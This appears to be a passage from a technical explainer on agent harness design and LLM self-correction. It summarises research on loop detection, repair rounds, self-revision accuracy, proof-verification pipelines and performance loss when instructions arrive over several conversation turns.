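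The 47 projects are under 1% of the total. The confirmed cases are loops that could run forever, but Hou and colleagues didn't observe any doing so. The scan also can't detect an agent that stays within its limits but makes no progress. A comparison with other methods found seven cases the scan had missed.

### Step limits, repeated calls and tests of progress

The simplest safeguard is a cap on steps, time or money. Common agent frameworks offer one, but a developer can disable it or put it in the wrong place. For example, if an outer program keeps restarting an agent that is allowed ten steps, the count starts again each time and the whole process has no limit. A cap also stops agents whether or not they are stuck, so a low cap cuts off useful work and a high one lets a stuck agent waste money.

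A harness can stop a stuck agent sooner by looking for repeated calls. Comparing the text alone misses calls that differ only in the order of their arguments, so Gumaan's harness also compares them after putting the arguments in a standard order. But some repeats are legitimate, such as checking every minute whether a job has finished. Reflexion's rule for ALFWorld allows for this by stepping in only when the same action gets the same response more than three times in a row. It also steps in after 30 actions of any kind. The first part of the rule would have stopped Funnel's agent early if the query returned the same rows each time. It would miss the lockbox agent's longer cycles, which a harness can find only by comparing whole sequences of actions.

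Once a harness has detected a loop, it can warn the model instead of stopping it. Yang, Liu and Sun (2026) tested this in *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling* with three models on 90 bug-fixing tasks. In one run, the agent made the same search three times, then switched to running tests after the harness added a reminder. Depending on the set-up, agents made a substantive change after 62% to 91% of justified warnings about longer unproductive stretches. Short reminders had the highest overall response rate. Yet the agents fixed about as many bugs as they did without help. As in Gumaan's office tasks, an agent that got out of a loop could try something else, but it still had to find a solution.

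A progress check measures whether the task itself has changed, such as through more passing tests or new evidence. It can catch an agent that never repeats itself exactly but still makes no progress. Progress is hard to define, however, because an agent may need to read several files before it can improve anything that a program can measure.

### Five rounds of repair, with and without structure

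More rounds of feedback can also make a working result worse. In *Declarative Data Services*, Ye and Lu (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.6 to build a data system for a stock or cryptocurrency trader, with a live price feed, several years of history and fast lookups. The harness checked whether the files were valid, the system started and a test query returned the expected data. If a check failed, the agent received the log and could try again, for up to five rounds in total.

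In the simplest version, the agent received only a description of what the trader needed. Other versions added the names of suitable products, then detailed notes on how to use and combine them. The structured version divided the work into stages. The agent first turned the request into a fixed list of requirements, then decided which parts the system needed and how data would flow between them. It then chose products, using the same notes, and wrote the code. Each version had ten runs.

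| Version | System started | Test query worked | Median cost | Median turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description only, five rounds | 2 of 10 | 2 of 10 | $5.76 | 268 |
| Description and product names, five rounds | 3 | 2 | $6.23 | 209 |
| Description, names and notes, five rounds | 6 | 4 | $5.06 | 229 |
| Structured, without repair rounds | 8 | 3 | $1.49 | 17.5 |
| Structured, five rounds | 10 | 10 | $1.94 | 44 |

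In one unstructured run, the first version of the system started properly and only the test query failed. In response, the agent redesigned the whole system and never got it to start again. A harness that tested for progress could have restored the earlier version. In another run, the log contained four reports that a message broker called Redpanda was "unhealthy", but no reason. The agent edited one file in each of the last three rounds and never fixed the problem. As with the raw errors in TextWorld, the feedback identified what had failed but didn't include enough information to fix it.

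The notes partly explain the structured version's success, especially since Ye and Lu had added some of them after failures on this task. But the agent with the same notes in its prompt and no stages succeeded only 4 times out of 10, so the structure seems to have helped too. The comparison was small, with one model and one main task, and the designers of the structured version ran it.

Repair rounds were useful once the design was settled. In the structured runs with five rounds, only 2 of 10 systems started on the first attempt. Later rounds could change only the code and configuration, and all 10 systems worked by the fourth round.

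## A model checking its own answer without outside help

The repair loops above relied on a program that checked whether an attempt succeeded. Many questions have no such program, so developers often have the model check its own answer. The harness sends the answer back with an instruction to look for mistakes, and the model keeps it or writes a new one. Researchers call this self-correction, or "intrinsic self-correction" to stress that the prompt contains no test results, search results or answer key.

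The loop brings in no new facts, so it can help only if the model is better at judging an answer than at producing one, or if the model needs more room to reason than a single call allows.

### Answer, critique, revision

Self-Refine, a prompting method from 2023, set the pattern for these loops. A single model writes an answer, then a critique of it, then a revision based on the critique, and the harness can repeat the last two steps. The method needs no training or tools. If the answer is a curt email, for example, the critique might be that it sounds rude, and the revision might add a greeting and a "please".

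*Beyond Output Critique* (Wan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) puts Self-Refine's average gain across tasks at 20%, but describes its gains in mathematical reasoning as modest.

Some of the gains came from clearer instructions rather than self-correction. In one of the original tests, the model had to write a text that used 20 to 30 given concepts. The first prompt did not make clear that all of them were required, but in the critique step the model had to identify the missing ones. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, stated the requirement in the first prompt. GPT-3.5 then covered 81.8% of the concepts in a single call, compared with 61.1% after the seven calls of the original loop. Revising the drafts from the clearer prompt lowered the figure to 75.1%.

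### The answer key inside the loop

Their main objection was that several earlier experiments on reasoning, including some with Reflexion, compared each answer with the correct one and ended the loop as soon as the two matched. The model therefore never had a chance to change a right answer to a wrong one. This method requires knowing the correct answer, which a user with a real question doesn't.

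Huang and colleagues ran such loops with and without the answer key, for up to two rounds of revision. Without the key, the model had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer. GSM8K consists of grade-school maths problems, and CommonSenseQA is a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. The models answered HotpotQA questions from memory. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Model and test | First answer | Revised with the key | One round without it | Two rounds without it |
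|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 |

Every score rose when the answer key was used, but none rose without it, and the CommonSenseQA score roughly halved. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options in CommonSenseQA often look somewhat relevant, so asking the model to reconsider pushes it towards one of them.

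The same instruction could lead the model to correct a wrong answer to one GSM8K problem and abandon a right answer to another. In the first problem, Christina has invited 16 friends and needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest, because a quarter of them won't come. Each bag costs $2. GPT-3.5 subtracted the four absent friends and also multiplied by 0.75, which counted the absences twice and gave $18. On review it dropped the extra step and reached the correct answer, $24. In the second problem, Terry eats two yogurts a day, and four yogurts cost $5. GPT-3.5 correctly calculated that he spends $75 in 30 days, but on review it wrongly reported a mistake and changed its answer to an incorrect one.

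The instruction was "Review your previous answer and find problems with your answer", which assumes that the answer has problems. But the researchers also tried three other, more neutral wordings on GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2, and these lowered accuracy too. They concluded that the models could not reliably judge whether their own reasoning was correct.

The gains of Self-Refine and the losses in the table both come from models that are long out of date, but the objection has held up better. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, a survey by Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, found that many studies with positive results had used answer keys or weak first prompts. It found no major study in which prompting alone produced self-correction on general tasks under fair conditions. Models could usually fix a mistake once they had reliable feedback about it, so the bottleneck was generating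 that feedback.

### Debate and voting at the same cost

Revision also takes extra model calls, which a developer could use in other ways. The simplest is to sample several answers and take the most common one. Yao and colleagues combined this kind of vote with ReAct. In debate, a more elaborate method, several copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers and answer again, for one or more rounds.

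Huang and colleagues compared the two on the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K, using three copies of GPT-3.5 and up to two rounds of debate. A single answer was right 76.7% of the time.

| Responses per problem | Vote | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 82.5% | |
| 6 | 85.3% | 83.2% |
| 9 | 88.2% | 83.0% |

Debate improved accuracy over a single answer, but voting improved it more with the same number of responses. The comparison slightly favors debate, because its later prompts include the other copies' answers and are therefore longer. Huang and colleagues regard debate as another form of voting, in which the models settle on an answer instead of a program counting the answers. Their test used copies of one model, which are likely to miss the same errors, so it does not show how a debate between different models would turn out.

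### Answers gained and answers lost

A revision can turn a wrong answer into a right one or a right answer into a wrong one. In every other case the score stays the same, so

change in accuracy = share moved from wrong to right − share moved from right to wrong

*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) reports both shares for five newer models. The tests include SAT, a type of logic puzzle; BBEH, a collection of hard reasoning tasks; and HLE (Humanity's Last Exam), a set of expert-level questions. The table gives some of the results as percentages of all questions.

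| Model and test | Right at first | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, SAT | 34.6 | 32.5 | 2.1 | +30.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, SAT | 75.6 | 17.9 | 0.0 | +17.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, multiple-choice BBEH | 35.0 | 12.75 | 13.25 | −0.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, multiple-choice HLE | 11.0 | 11.0 | 8.5 | +2.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, multiple-choice HLE | 34.2 | 10.6 | 9.3 | +1.2 |

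Revision changed whether Haiku's answer was right on 26% of the BBEH questions, but the gains and losses cancelled out, so the last column shows little change. On HLE, Haiku started with 11 points of right answers and lost 8.5 of them, yet its score still rose because it had so many wrong answers that revision could correct. This looks more like switching between guesses than finding errors.

In the pooled results for the five models, revision raised the score on every test, which it had not done for the 2023 models. But Stav and colleagues did not compare revision with a vote among several answers, so it is unclear which would score higher with the same amount of computation.

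The starting accuracy matters a great deal. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, separates it from the model's behaviour. Let A be the accuracy of the first answers, R the recovery rate (the fraction of wrong answers that revision fixes) and H the harm rate (the fraction of right answers that it spoils). Then

change in accuracy = (1 − A) × R − A × H

When Mistral revises its SAT answers, it corrects about 50% of the wrong ones (R) and changes about 6% of the right ones to wrong (H). For Haiku on BBEH, R is about 20% and H about 38%. The formula gives zero when the starting accuracy, A, equals R / (R + H), and revision raises accuracy only when A is below that point. With Mistral's SAT rates, the point is 89%, and a model that started at 95% would lose about 3 points.

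GPT-4's score on GSM8K fell after revision, but 95.5% of its first answers were already right. At that accuracy, revision could raise the score only if the recovery rate was more than 21 times the harm rate.

### Why it helps if answers are easy to check

SAT puzzles are hard to solve but easy to check. The model receives a formula such as (A or B) and (not A or C) and (not B or not C), and must set each letter to true or false so that every bracket is true. Suppose it first sets all three to true. Substituting these values shows that the last bracket is false, so the model needs to reconsider B or C. If it changes B to false, every bracket is true, so it has a clear reason to stop.

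When answers are easy to check, a model can therefore find and repair the wrong ones and confirm the right ones, which it then leaves alone. In Stav and colleagues' SAT tests, no model changed more than 2.1% of the answers from right to wrong, compared with up to 13.25% on BBEH and HLE. A question about which film to recommend has no comparable check, and revision brought little or no gain on that part of BBEH.

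To test whether this holds more widely, the researchers had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 rate how easy the answers to each BBEH sub-task were to verify. The ratings correlated with the average gain from revision (a rank correlation of 0.65, where 1 would be a perfect match). Ratings of how much reasoning a sub-task needed correlated less strongly with the gain, at 0.54. The comparison between SAT and the other tests is imperfect because the models revised directly on SAT but wrote a critique first on BBEH and HLE.

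Some questions are easier to check than to answer because they split into parts. Kamoi and colleagues give the example of listing politicians born in New York, where a model can check each name on a doubtful list separately. They also expected self-correction to work on the Game of 24, where the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24, since anyone can check a proposed answer by calculating it.

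Wan and colleagues found that one round of Self-Refine lowered DeepSeek-R1's score on Game of 24 puzzles from 84.7% to 52.0%. Revision changed 5.1% of its answers from wrong to right and 37.8% from right to wrong. The same method nearly doubled GPT-4o's score, which started at 17.4%. Answers to these puzzles are easy to check, but checking helps only if the model does it and keeps an answer that passes.

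Wan and colleagues propose a method that omits the critique. The model instead describes the task in general terms, including its variables and constraints, and solves it again from that description. This raised GPT-4o-mini's score on the Game of 24 from 38.8% to 87.8%. DeepSeek-R1 gained only one point, and its revisions still changed 11.2% of the answers from right to wrong.

### A pipeline for olympiad proofs

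The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) sets school students six problems that each require a full proof. In *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, Huang and Yang (2025) describe a loop in which one model drafts, checks and corrects such proofs without web search, code or any other tool. It has six steps:

1. **Draft.** The model writes a solution. The prompt puts rigour above reaching an answer and asks for partial results instead of guesses if the model can't finish.
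2. **Self-improvement.** The model reviews its draft and tries to improve it.
3. **Verification.** With a new prompt that makes it a strict grader, the model goes through the solution step by step and writes a bug report.
4. **Review of the report (optional).** The model deletes complaints that are themselves mistaken.
5. **Correction.** The model revises the solution using the report, and the loop returns to step 3.
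6. **Decision.** The pipeline accepts a solution that passes verification five times. It rejects one that still has critical errors or major gaps after repeated corrections.

The grader's prompt tells the model not to repair anything. The model must quote each problem passage and classify it as a critical error or a justification gap. A critical error breaks the argument, as when a proof concludes from A > B and C > D that A − C > B − D. (Since 5 > 4 and 10 > 1, this would make −5 greater than 3.) The model then skips whatever depends on the error but still checks independent parts, such as the other cases of the proof. A justification gap is a step that may be true but needs a better argument. The model assumes the step is true and keeps checking, so one report can cover the whole proof.

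The pipeline solved five of the six problems from 2025 with each of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5. MathArena, which evaluates models on mathematics contests, had tested the same models without the pipeline. Each model wrote 32 solutions per problem and selected the one it judged best. Human graders scored the selected solutions at 31.6% for Gemini, 21.4% for Grok and 38.1% for GPT-5.

Huang and Yang first hinted that Gemini should use induction on one problem and coordinates on another, but later solved both without hints by using more computation. They also ran the pipeline more than once per problem and did not match its computation to that used for the 32 solutions. MathArena's own test of the pipeline is therefore valuable. On a 2025 contest for university students, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94.5% with the pipeline, which ranks 3rd in a field of 434, and 57.7% alone, which ranks 92nd.

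The pipeline failed with all three models on Problem 6, which is to find the fewest rectangular tiles that cover a grid except for one square in each row and column. Gemini's attempted proof assumed that every tile lies wholly to the left or wholly to the right of the uncovered squares. But a tile several rows high can be to the left of the uncovered square in one row and to the right of it in another.

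### How this fits with the 2023 failures

The pipeline's success conflicts less with the 2023 results than it seems to. Nearly all of GPT-4's first answers on GSM8K were right, so revision had more room to introduce errors than to fix them. The first drafts of the olympiad proofs were mostly poor, so revising them risked spoiling few good answers.

Part of the gain may also come from extra reasoning rather than from checking. Gemini 2.5 Pro could use at most 32,768 reasoning tokens in one call, and it almost always used them all on the first draft. Step 2 gave it up to 32,768 more. Huang and Yang saw clear improvements at this step, before the verifier had run.

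The verifier probably accounts for much of the rest. A written proof can be inspected line by line, but that alone isn't enough. GPT-3.5 also wrote out its steps for Terry's yogurts and still misjudged them. The newer models seem better at judging answers. Huang and Yang observed that their verifier seldom missed a critical error, but they did not measure how often. Their prompt also allows the verifier to find nothing wrong, whereas the 2023 instruction asked for problems and then for an improved answer. They did not remove these features one at a time, so their results don't show how much each contributed.

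Requiring a proof to pass five checks in a row made acceptance stricter. If a verifier missed a certain error 30% of the time and the checks were independent, the flawed proof would pass all five only 0.24% of the time. In practice the same model may miss the same error repeatedly, so the true figure could be much higher. Repeated checks also reject more sound proofs. Under the same assumption, if a verifier wrongly objected to a sound proof 10% of the time, the proof would pass all five checks only 59% of the time. These rejections matter less in a loop that can review the objection, reword the proof and try again.

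### When to accept a revision

Most questions don't justify a pipeline like this. Zhang examined whether a system with one chance to revise its answer should always revise, never revise or decide case by case. The study covers 29 open models on GSM8K, BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) and Corr2Cause (questions about cause and correlation).

Having models revise every answer lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause. Zhang tried five revision instructions on the same BoolQ answers from 11 models, and all five lowered the average score. The neutral instruction lowered it the least, and more forceful instructions to switch answers changed more right answers to wrong than wrong answers to right.

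A large gain is not always evidence of good checking. Llama-3.1-8B rose from 17% to 43% on GSM8K, even though revision made 19% of its initially correct answers wrong. Its first score is suspiciously low, since *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports an average first score of 86% on GSM8K for a group of models that included this one. The second pass may mainly have made up for a poor first attempt.

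Zhang trained a small classifier, called a gate, to predict from each first answer whether revising it would help. The gate used signals such as the model's confidence and the answer's format.

| Model and test | Never revise | Always revise | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, BoolQ | 80.8% | 72.3% | 86.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 43.0% | 43.6% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, Corr2Cause | 56.1% | 83.7% | 56.1% |

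The gate helped Qwen2.5-7B, made almost no difference for Llama and hurt Qwen3-Coder, where it prevented a gain of almost 28 points. Zhang calls these results exploratory, because the surviving records are not enough to establish that every gate was tested on questions not used during its development. Even so, the results suggest that a developer should measure both simple policies on the task at hand before considering whether a gate adds anything.

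### Training models to correct themselves

A developer can also train the model to check its work. Kamoi and colleagues found that training on examples of feedback and revision enables self-correction, but most methods they surveyed needed more than 100,000 examples. Later methods use reinforcement learning. S²R, for example, rewards a model for verifying and correcting its answer as it writes.

*DeepSeekMath-V2* describes how DeepSeek trained a system to check its own proofs. The company trained one model to grade proofs against a rubric and another to check the grader. It then used the grades as the reward for training a generator that criticises and repairs its own proofs. The resulting system reached gold-medal level on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems.

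Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, already do some checking within a single call, so an outer loop has less to add. Tie and colleagues tested a range of correction methods and found that DeepSeek-V3, which has learned some of these habits from a reasoning model, stayed close to its starting score on most tasks. Across all the models they tested, Self-Refine raised the average score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, by 22 points. But the starting average was only 18.6%, so weak first attempts may explain part of that gain.

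### Generators and verifiers in 2026

The olympiad pipeline's division of labour has become common in systems for research mathematics. One model call proposes a proof, another looks for faults, and the harness passes the faults back. Google DeepMind (2026) built its agent Aletheia this way. Its verifier releases solutions it judges correct and sends those with small faults to a reviser. Aletheia can also report that it has failed, which saved time for the researchers working with it. It also has web search, so it doesn't rely on self-checking alone.

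Bolzano, an open-source system, shows more clearly what such a loop can do without tools. In *Bolzano*, Zámečník, Kripner and colleagues (2026) ran it on about 3,800 open problems that other models had extracted from research papers. In each round, a prover worked on the problem, a verifier criticised the result and updated a shared set of notes and proofs, and a summariser recorded the progress. GPT-5.5 had four rounds per problem, and GPT-5.6 Sol had two. The loop ended when the rounds ran out, whether or not it had found a solution.

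The system and later screening picked out 485 promising results, and the researchers estimate, partly from judgements by models, that 214 of them solved the problem. For problems from STOC 2026, a leading computer science conference, they counted only four results, which they had checked carefully and the original papers' authors had confirmed. In two cases, those authors reviewed only the main idea. One of the four results is a polynomial in two variables, with rational coefficients, that is zero or less at only one point, which is irrational.

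Solving about 200 open problems is remarkable for a loop without tools, but the verifier did not make the loop's output trustworthy. The failures included invalid arguments, missing assumptions, proofs of a weaker statement than the one posed in the paper, and rediscoveries of known results. Zámečník and colleagues did not run the same models without the loop, so it is unknown how many of the successes were due to it.

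Shared notes create a further risk. If the verifier accepts a false lemma (an intermediate result), later calls may build on it and repeat it with growing confidence. *Turing Agent* (2026) lists two more systems, Danus and Ansatz, that store intermediate claims based on a model's review. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) warns that a weak verifier can ruin a whole run in such a system, because false lemmas pile up faster than anyone can remove them. It proposes a stricter verifier, OSVerify, which aims to reject as many invalid proofs as possible while keeping the share of valid proofs it rejects below a small fixed limit.

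Giving a verifier less to judge at once can also make it stricter. The prompt in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) has an agent split a proof into the smallest possible deductions, without leaving out any sentence that has mathematical content. The agent must prove any outside fact or give a precise source for it, and leave the step open if it can do neither. *ReasFlow* (2026) reports that a strict verifier in its loop caught circular arguments, hidden assumptions and badly handled boundary cases, but still advises people to check the finished proofs.

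The alternative is to write proofs in a formal language such as Lean, so that a program can check them. Aarhus University distinguishes systems that do this from informal ones, whose proofs experts must check. The checking program provides external feedback, and some systems now combine it with a reviewing model. In *Humanize Olympiad Agents*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) describe a worker that writes a Lean proof and a reviewer that compares it with the original problem. The reviewer can't see the worker's reasoning or edit its proof, which makes it harder for the worker's assumptions to affect the review.

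Four models attempted the 2026 IMO both in this loop and as ordinary coding agents. With the loop, Kimi K3 solved six problems instead of four, and GLM-5.3 solved four instead of two. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six either way, and DeepSeek V4 Pro solved four. The loop used more computation than the single agents, and the experiment does not separate the reviewer's contribution from Lean's. Their roles differ because Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement means the same as the original problem.

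## Instructions given over several turns of a conversation

In the loops described so far, the model received its whole task at the start. But chatbot users often begin with a vague request and add the details later. *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) measured how much worse models do when the same instruction arrives in pieces.

By the last turn, the transcript contains everything a complete prompt would, but also the model's earlier replies, which it wrote before it had all the instructions.

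### One problem in five messages

One test problem comes from GSM8K. Josh buys a house for $80,000 and spends $50,000 on repairs, which raises the house's value by 150%. How much profit does he make? The house is now worth $200,000 and he spent $130,000 in total, so the answer is $70,000.

Laban and colleagues split this problem into five messages. In the first, the user says only that Josh sold his home and asks about his profit. The next three give the purchase price, the cost of the repairs and the 150% rise. In the last, the user says they know nothing else and repeats the question.

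A language model split each instruction into pieces, and the researchers reviewed and edited every result. They kept an instruction only if models given the pieces as a list in one prompt, whether in order or shuffled, did at least 80% as well as with the original wording.

In the conversations, GPT-4o-mini played the user. It had all the pieces of the instruction and revealed at most one per turn, choosing whichever fitted best, such as one that answered a question from the tested model. Nobody told the tested model that its instructions would come in pieces. Another part of the harness detected answers in the model's replies and graded them. The conversation ended when an answer was correct or no pieces were left. A model could try an answer at every turn and get credit for its best one, whereas with the full instruction it had only one attempt.

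The six tasks were writing Python functions, writing database queries, calling the functions of a program such as a music player, solving maths problems, captioning tables, and summarising about 20 documents with citations. Each task had 90 to 120 instructions. Laban and colleagues ran every instruction ten times per setting on 15 models from eight developers, which produced more than 200,000 conversations.

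### Average, best and worst runs

Models normally choose their words partly at random, so an instruction can succeed in one run and fail in the next. The researchers scored each run from 0 to 100 and calculated three figures per instruction, which they then averaged over all instructions:

- Average performance (P) is the mean of the ten scores.
- Aptitude (A) is the 90th percentile of the scores, which shows how well the model does in its best runs.
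- Unreliability (U) is the 90th percentile minus the 10th, the gap between good runs and bad ones.

They give an imaginary example with ten instructions, ten runs of each, and only right (100) or wrong (0) answers.

| Case | Correct runs | P | A | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full instruction | 10 of 10 on nine instructions, none on the tenth | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| Split, with lower aptitude | 10 of 10 on six instructions, none on the other four | 60 | 60 | 0 |
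| Split, with lower reliability | 6 or 7 of 10 on nine instructions, none on the tenth | 60 | 90 | 90 |

Both split cases have the same average. When aptitude drops, the model can no longer solve three of the nine problems. When reliability drops, it can still solve all nine but fails a third of the time.

### What splitting the instruction does

Every model did worse on every task when the instruction came in pieces, and scores fell by 39% on average. As a control, the researchers also put all the pieces into one prompt as a list. Models then kept 95.1% of their full-instruction performance, so the rewording explains little of the drop. GPT-4.1's scores are typical of the stronger models:

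| Task | Full instruction | All pieces in one prompt | One piece per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Function calls | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| Maths problems | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Table captions | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| Summaries | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

Aptitude fell by 16% on average, while unreliability rose by 112%. GPT-4.1's unreliability rose from 14 points to 47. But these measures are coarse for tasks where an answer is either right or wrong. An instruction that succeeds in three runs out of ten and one that succeeds in seven both score 100 for aptitude and 100 for unreliability. A general fall in success rates therefore appears mostly as higher unreliability.

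Using a stronger model or a reasoning model didn't fix the problem. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost about as much as the others. Removing the deliberate randomness didn't help much either. At the lowest setting, GPT-4o's unreliability fell to 2.8 points with full instructions but stayed around 30 with split instructions. Some variation remains even at that setting, and a small difference in an early reply can change all the later ones.

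In a smaller test with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, Laban and colleagues divided the same instructions into two to eight pieces, and dividing them into just two caused most of the drop in performance. These instructions were more complex than average, so the models may do better on a simple request split in two.

Performance does not drop on some tasks. For example, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini's scores did not fall when the researchers gave them a German document to translate two sentences at a time. The earlier translation remains valid when new sentences arrive, whereas a new fact about Josh's house changes the whole answer.

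### How an early guess spoils the answer

In one conversation with Llama-3.1-8B, the user asks for the total calories in Andrew's pastries without saying what he baked. The model makes up four pastries, including a chocolate croissant and a raspberry mille-feuille, and estimates the calories in each. Over the next five turns, the user explains that there are 200 mini cinnamon rolls and 300 mini blueberry muffins, and gives enough information to work out the calories in each. The model adds the real pastries to its list as types E and F and keeps revising the imaginary ones. It correctly calculates 40,000 calories for the rolls and 45,000 for the muffins, but in the last turn it gives only the figure for the muffins instead of the total of 85,000.

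Laban and colleagues propose four causes. The first is answering too early. On the maths and Python tasks, the average score was 30.9 when the model first tried an answer in the opening fifth of the conversation and 64.4 when it waited until the last fifth. This correlation may not be causal, since models may have waited more often on problems they found easier.

A model also relies too much on its earlier answers. When a new requirement arrives, it patches its previous answer instead of starting afresh, and its answers get longer. Even the correct Python programs were 27% longer than those written from a full instruction.

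Models also use information from the middle of a conversation less than information from the beginning or end. In the summary task, which added new documents each turn, 20% of the citations in the eighth summary were to documents from the eighth turn and 13% to those from the first, but only 8% each to those from the second and third.

The last proposed cause is long replies, which can contain more assumptions that the model may later confuse with the user's requirements. On the Python task, the runs with the shortest replies scored 55.3 and those with the longest scored 42.5. The function-call task was the only one where the runs with the shortest replies scored lowest.

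### Repeating the earlier instructions

If models lose track of what the user said, a harness could remind them. Laban and colleagues tried two ways of doing this on four of the tasks. In one, the user repeated all the earlier pieces at every turn. In the other, the conversation ran as usual until the end, when the user told the model that its answers had been wrong, listed every piece and asked it to try again.

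| Setting | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Full instruction | 93.0 | 86.8 |
| All pieces in one prompt | 90.9 | 84.4 |
| One piece per turn | 59.1 | 50.4 |
| One per turn, repeating earlier pieces | 65.3 | 61.8 |
| One per turn, with everything restated at the end | 76.6 | 66.5 |

Restating all the instructions in the last message helped more, but a harness usually can't determine in advance which message will be the last. The result is also the clearest evidence that the earlier conversation hurts performance. The last message contained the same instructions as the single prompt, but GPT-4o scored 14 points lower with the earlier exchange in its transcript than with the single prompt alone.

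Telling GPT-4o at the start that the user might not provide everything at once, and that it could ask for clarification, raised its average score by only about one point.

### Users who change their minds

That study first appeared in May 2025, and the models it tested are now old. Its simulated users also only added information, while real users change their minds. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) tested newer models on three ways a request can change. A user who asks for a restaurant in New York might then add a detail (they are vegan), revise one (Brooklyn instead) or switch to a related task (book a table).

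The researchers built each conversation backwards from an existing test problem. The last turn always ends with the original problem, so its answer key or test program still works. In the earlier turns, the user gives invented values and later corrects them, and asks related questions before the original one. In the main experiment, each conversation had seven turns with two changes of each kind. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved with the original single prompt and with the changing conversation. BIRD-SQL involves database queries, and BrowseComp+ consists of difficult research questions.

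| Model | GSM8K | BIRD-SQL | BrowseComp+ | SWE-Bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 99.0 → 80.5 | 80 → 71 | 65 → 57 | 86 → 80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.0 → 82.0 | 75 → 72 | 51 → 40 | 86 → 84 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 96.5 → 78.5 | 76 → 53 | 36 → 15 | 76 → 76 |
| GPT 5.1 | 98.0 → 82.0 | 72 → 66 | 49 → 34 | 72 → 0 |

GPT 5.5 lost 18.5 points on grade-school maths but only 6 on real software problems, which are much harder. The software test had only 50 problems, so a 6-point drop is three problems. Unlike a model answering a maths question, a coding agent can also reread the files and run tests, which may help it recover from a misunderstanding.

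GPT 5.1 used up the 100 tool calls that the harness allowed per turn, so its zero on the 50 software problems doesn't mean that it misunderstood all of them. It ran or edited code in fewer than four of every 100 calls and used the rest to search and read files. Grok 4.20 and Mistral Large 3 also scored zero. Tack and colleagues had doubled the limit for DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.6, which tended to reach it, so the software scores partly reflect how many calls each model was allowed.

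On GSM8K, switching tasks hurt accuracy the most. GPT 5.5 scored 96.0% when the user only added details, 97.0% when they only revised them and 87.5% when they only switched tasks. The researchers also asked GPT 5.1 what the user currently wanted after each turn of some conversations. It was right 98% of the time with two added details, 96% with two revisions and 82% with two switches, so at least some of the wrong answers came from solving the wrong problem.

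A reminder also helped on the database queries. In conversations where the user switched tasks, restating the user's current request in full at every turn raised GPT 5.5's score from 65% to 75%, still below the 80% it scored with a single prompt.

### Whether extra turns do harm by themselves

A conversation with more changes is also longer, so Tack and colleagues tested length separately with GPT 5.1 on GSM8K. With one change of each kind over four turns, the model solved 87.0% of the problems. When they stretched the conversation to seven turns by repeating messages without changing the request, the score did not drop (87.5%). With six real changes over seven turns, it was 82.0%.

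This holds for repeated messages, but not for every kind of extra turn. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) took 414 of the split instructions from the original experiment and inserted different exchanges into the same conversations. In one problem, a chef buys four 50-pound bags of onions at $1.50 a pound, which costs $300. The user might ask two questions about the number of bags, such as why it matters for the result. Or the user might suggest two bags instead, which would make the answer $150, and then either accept or reject that change. The figures are averages for eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5.

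| How the user gives the task | Correct |
|---|---|
| In one message | 91.7% |
| In pieces | 55.4% |
| In pieces, with two questions that change nothing | 51.0% |
| In pieces, with an accepted change | 49.9% |
| In pieces, with a rejected change | 47.4% |

The two questions lowered performance by 4.4 points, even though they didn't change the task. Unlike a repeated instruction, they prompt the model to write explanations, which then stay in the transcript.

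A rejected change harms performance more than an accepted one, which is surprising because the model only has to carry on as before. In one problem, Jairus earns $0.80 per task and Jenny $0.50, and each completes 20 tasks. The user suggests raising Jairus's rate to $0.90, then rejects the idea. GPT-5.6 Luna still used $0.90 and answered that Jairus earns $8 more, when the correct answer was $6. About 60% of the new errors after a rejection contained the rejected value or wording. With four rejected suggestions, the average score of four models dropped by 20.8 points.

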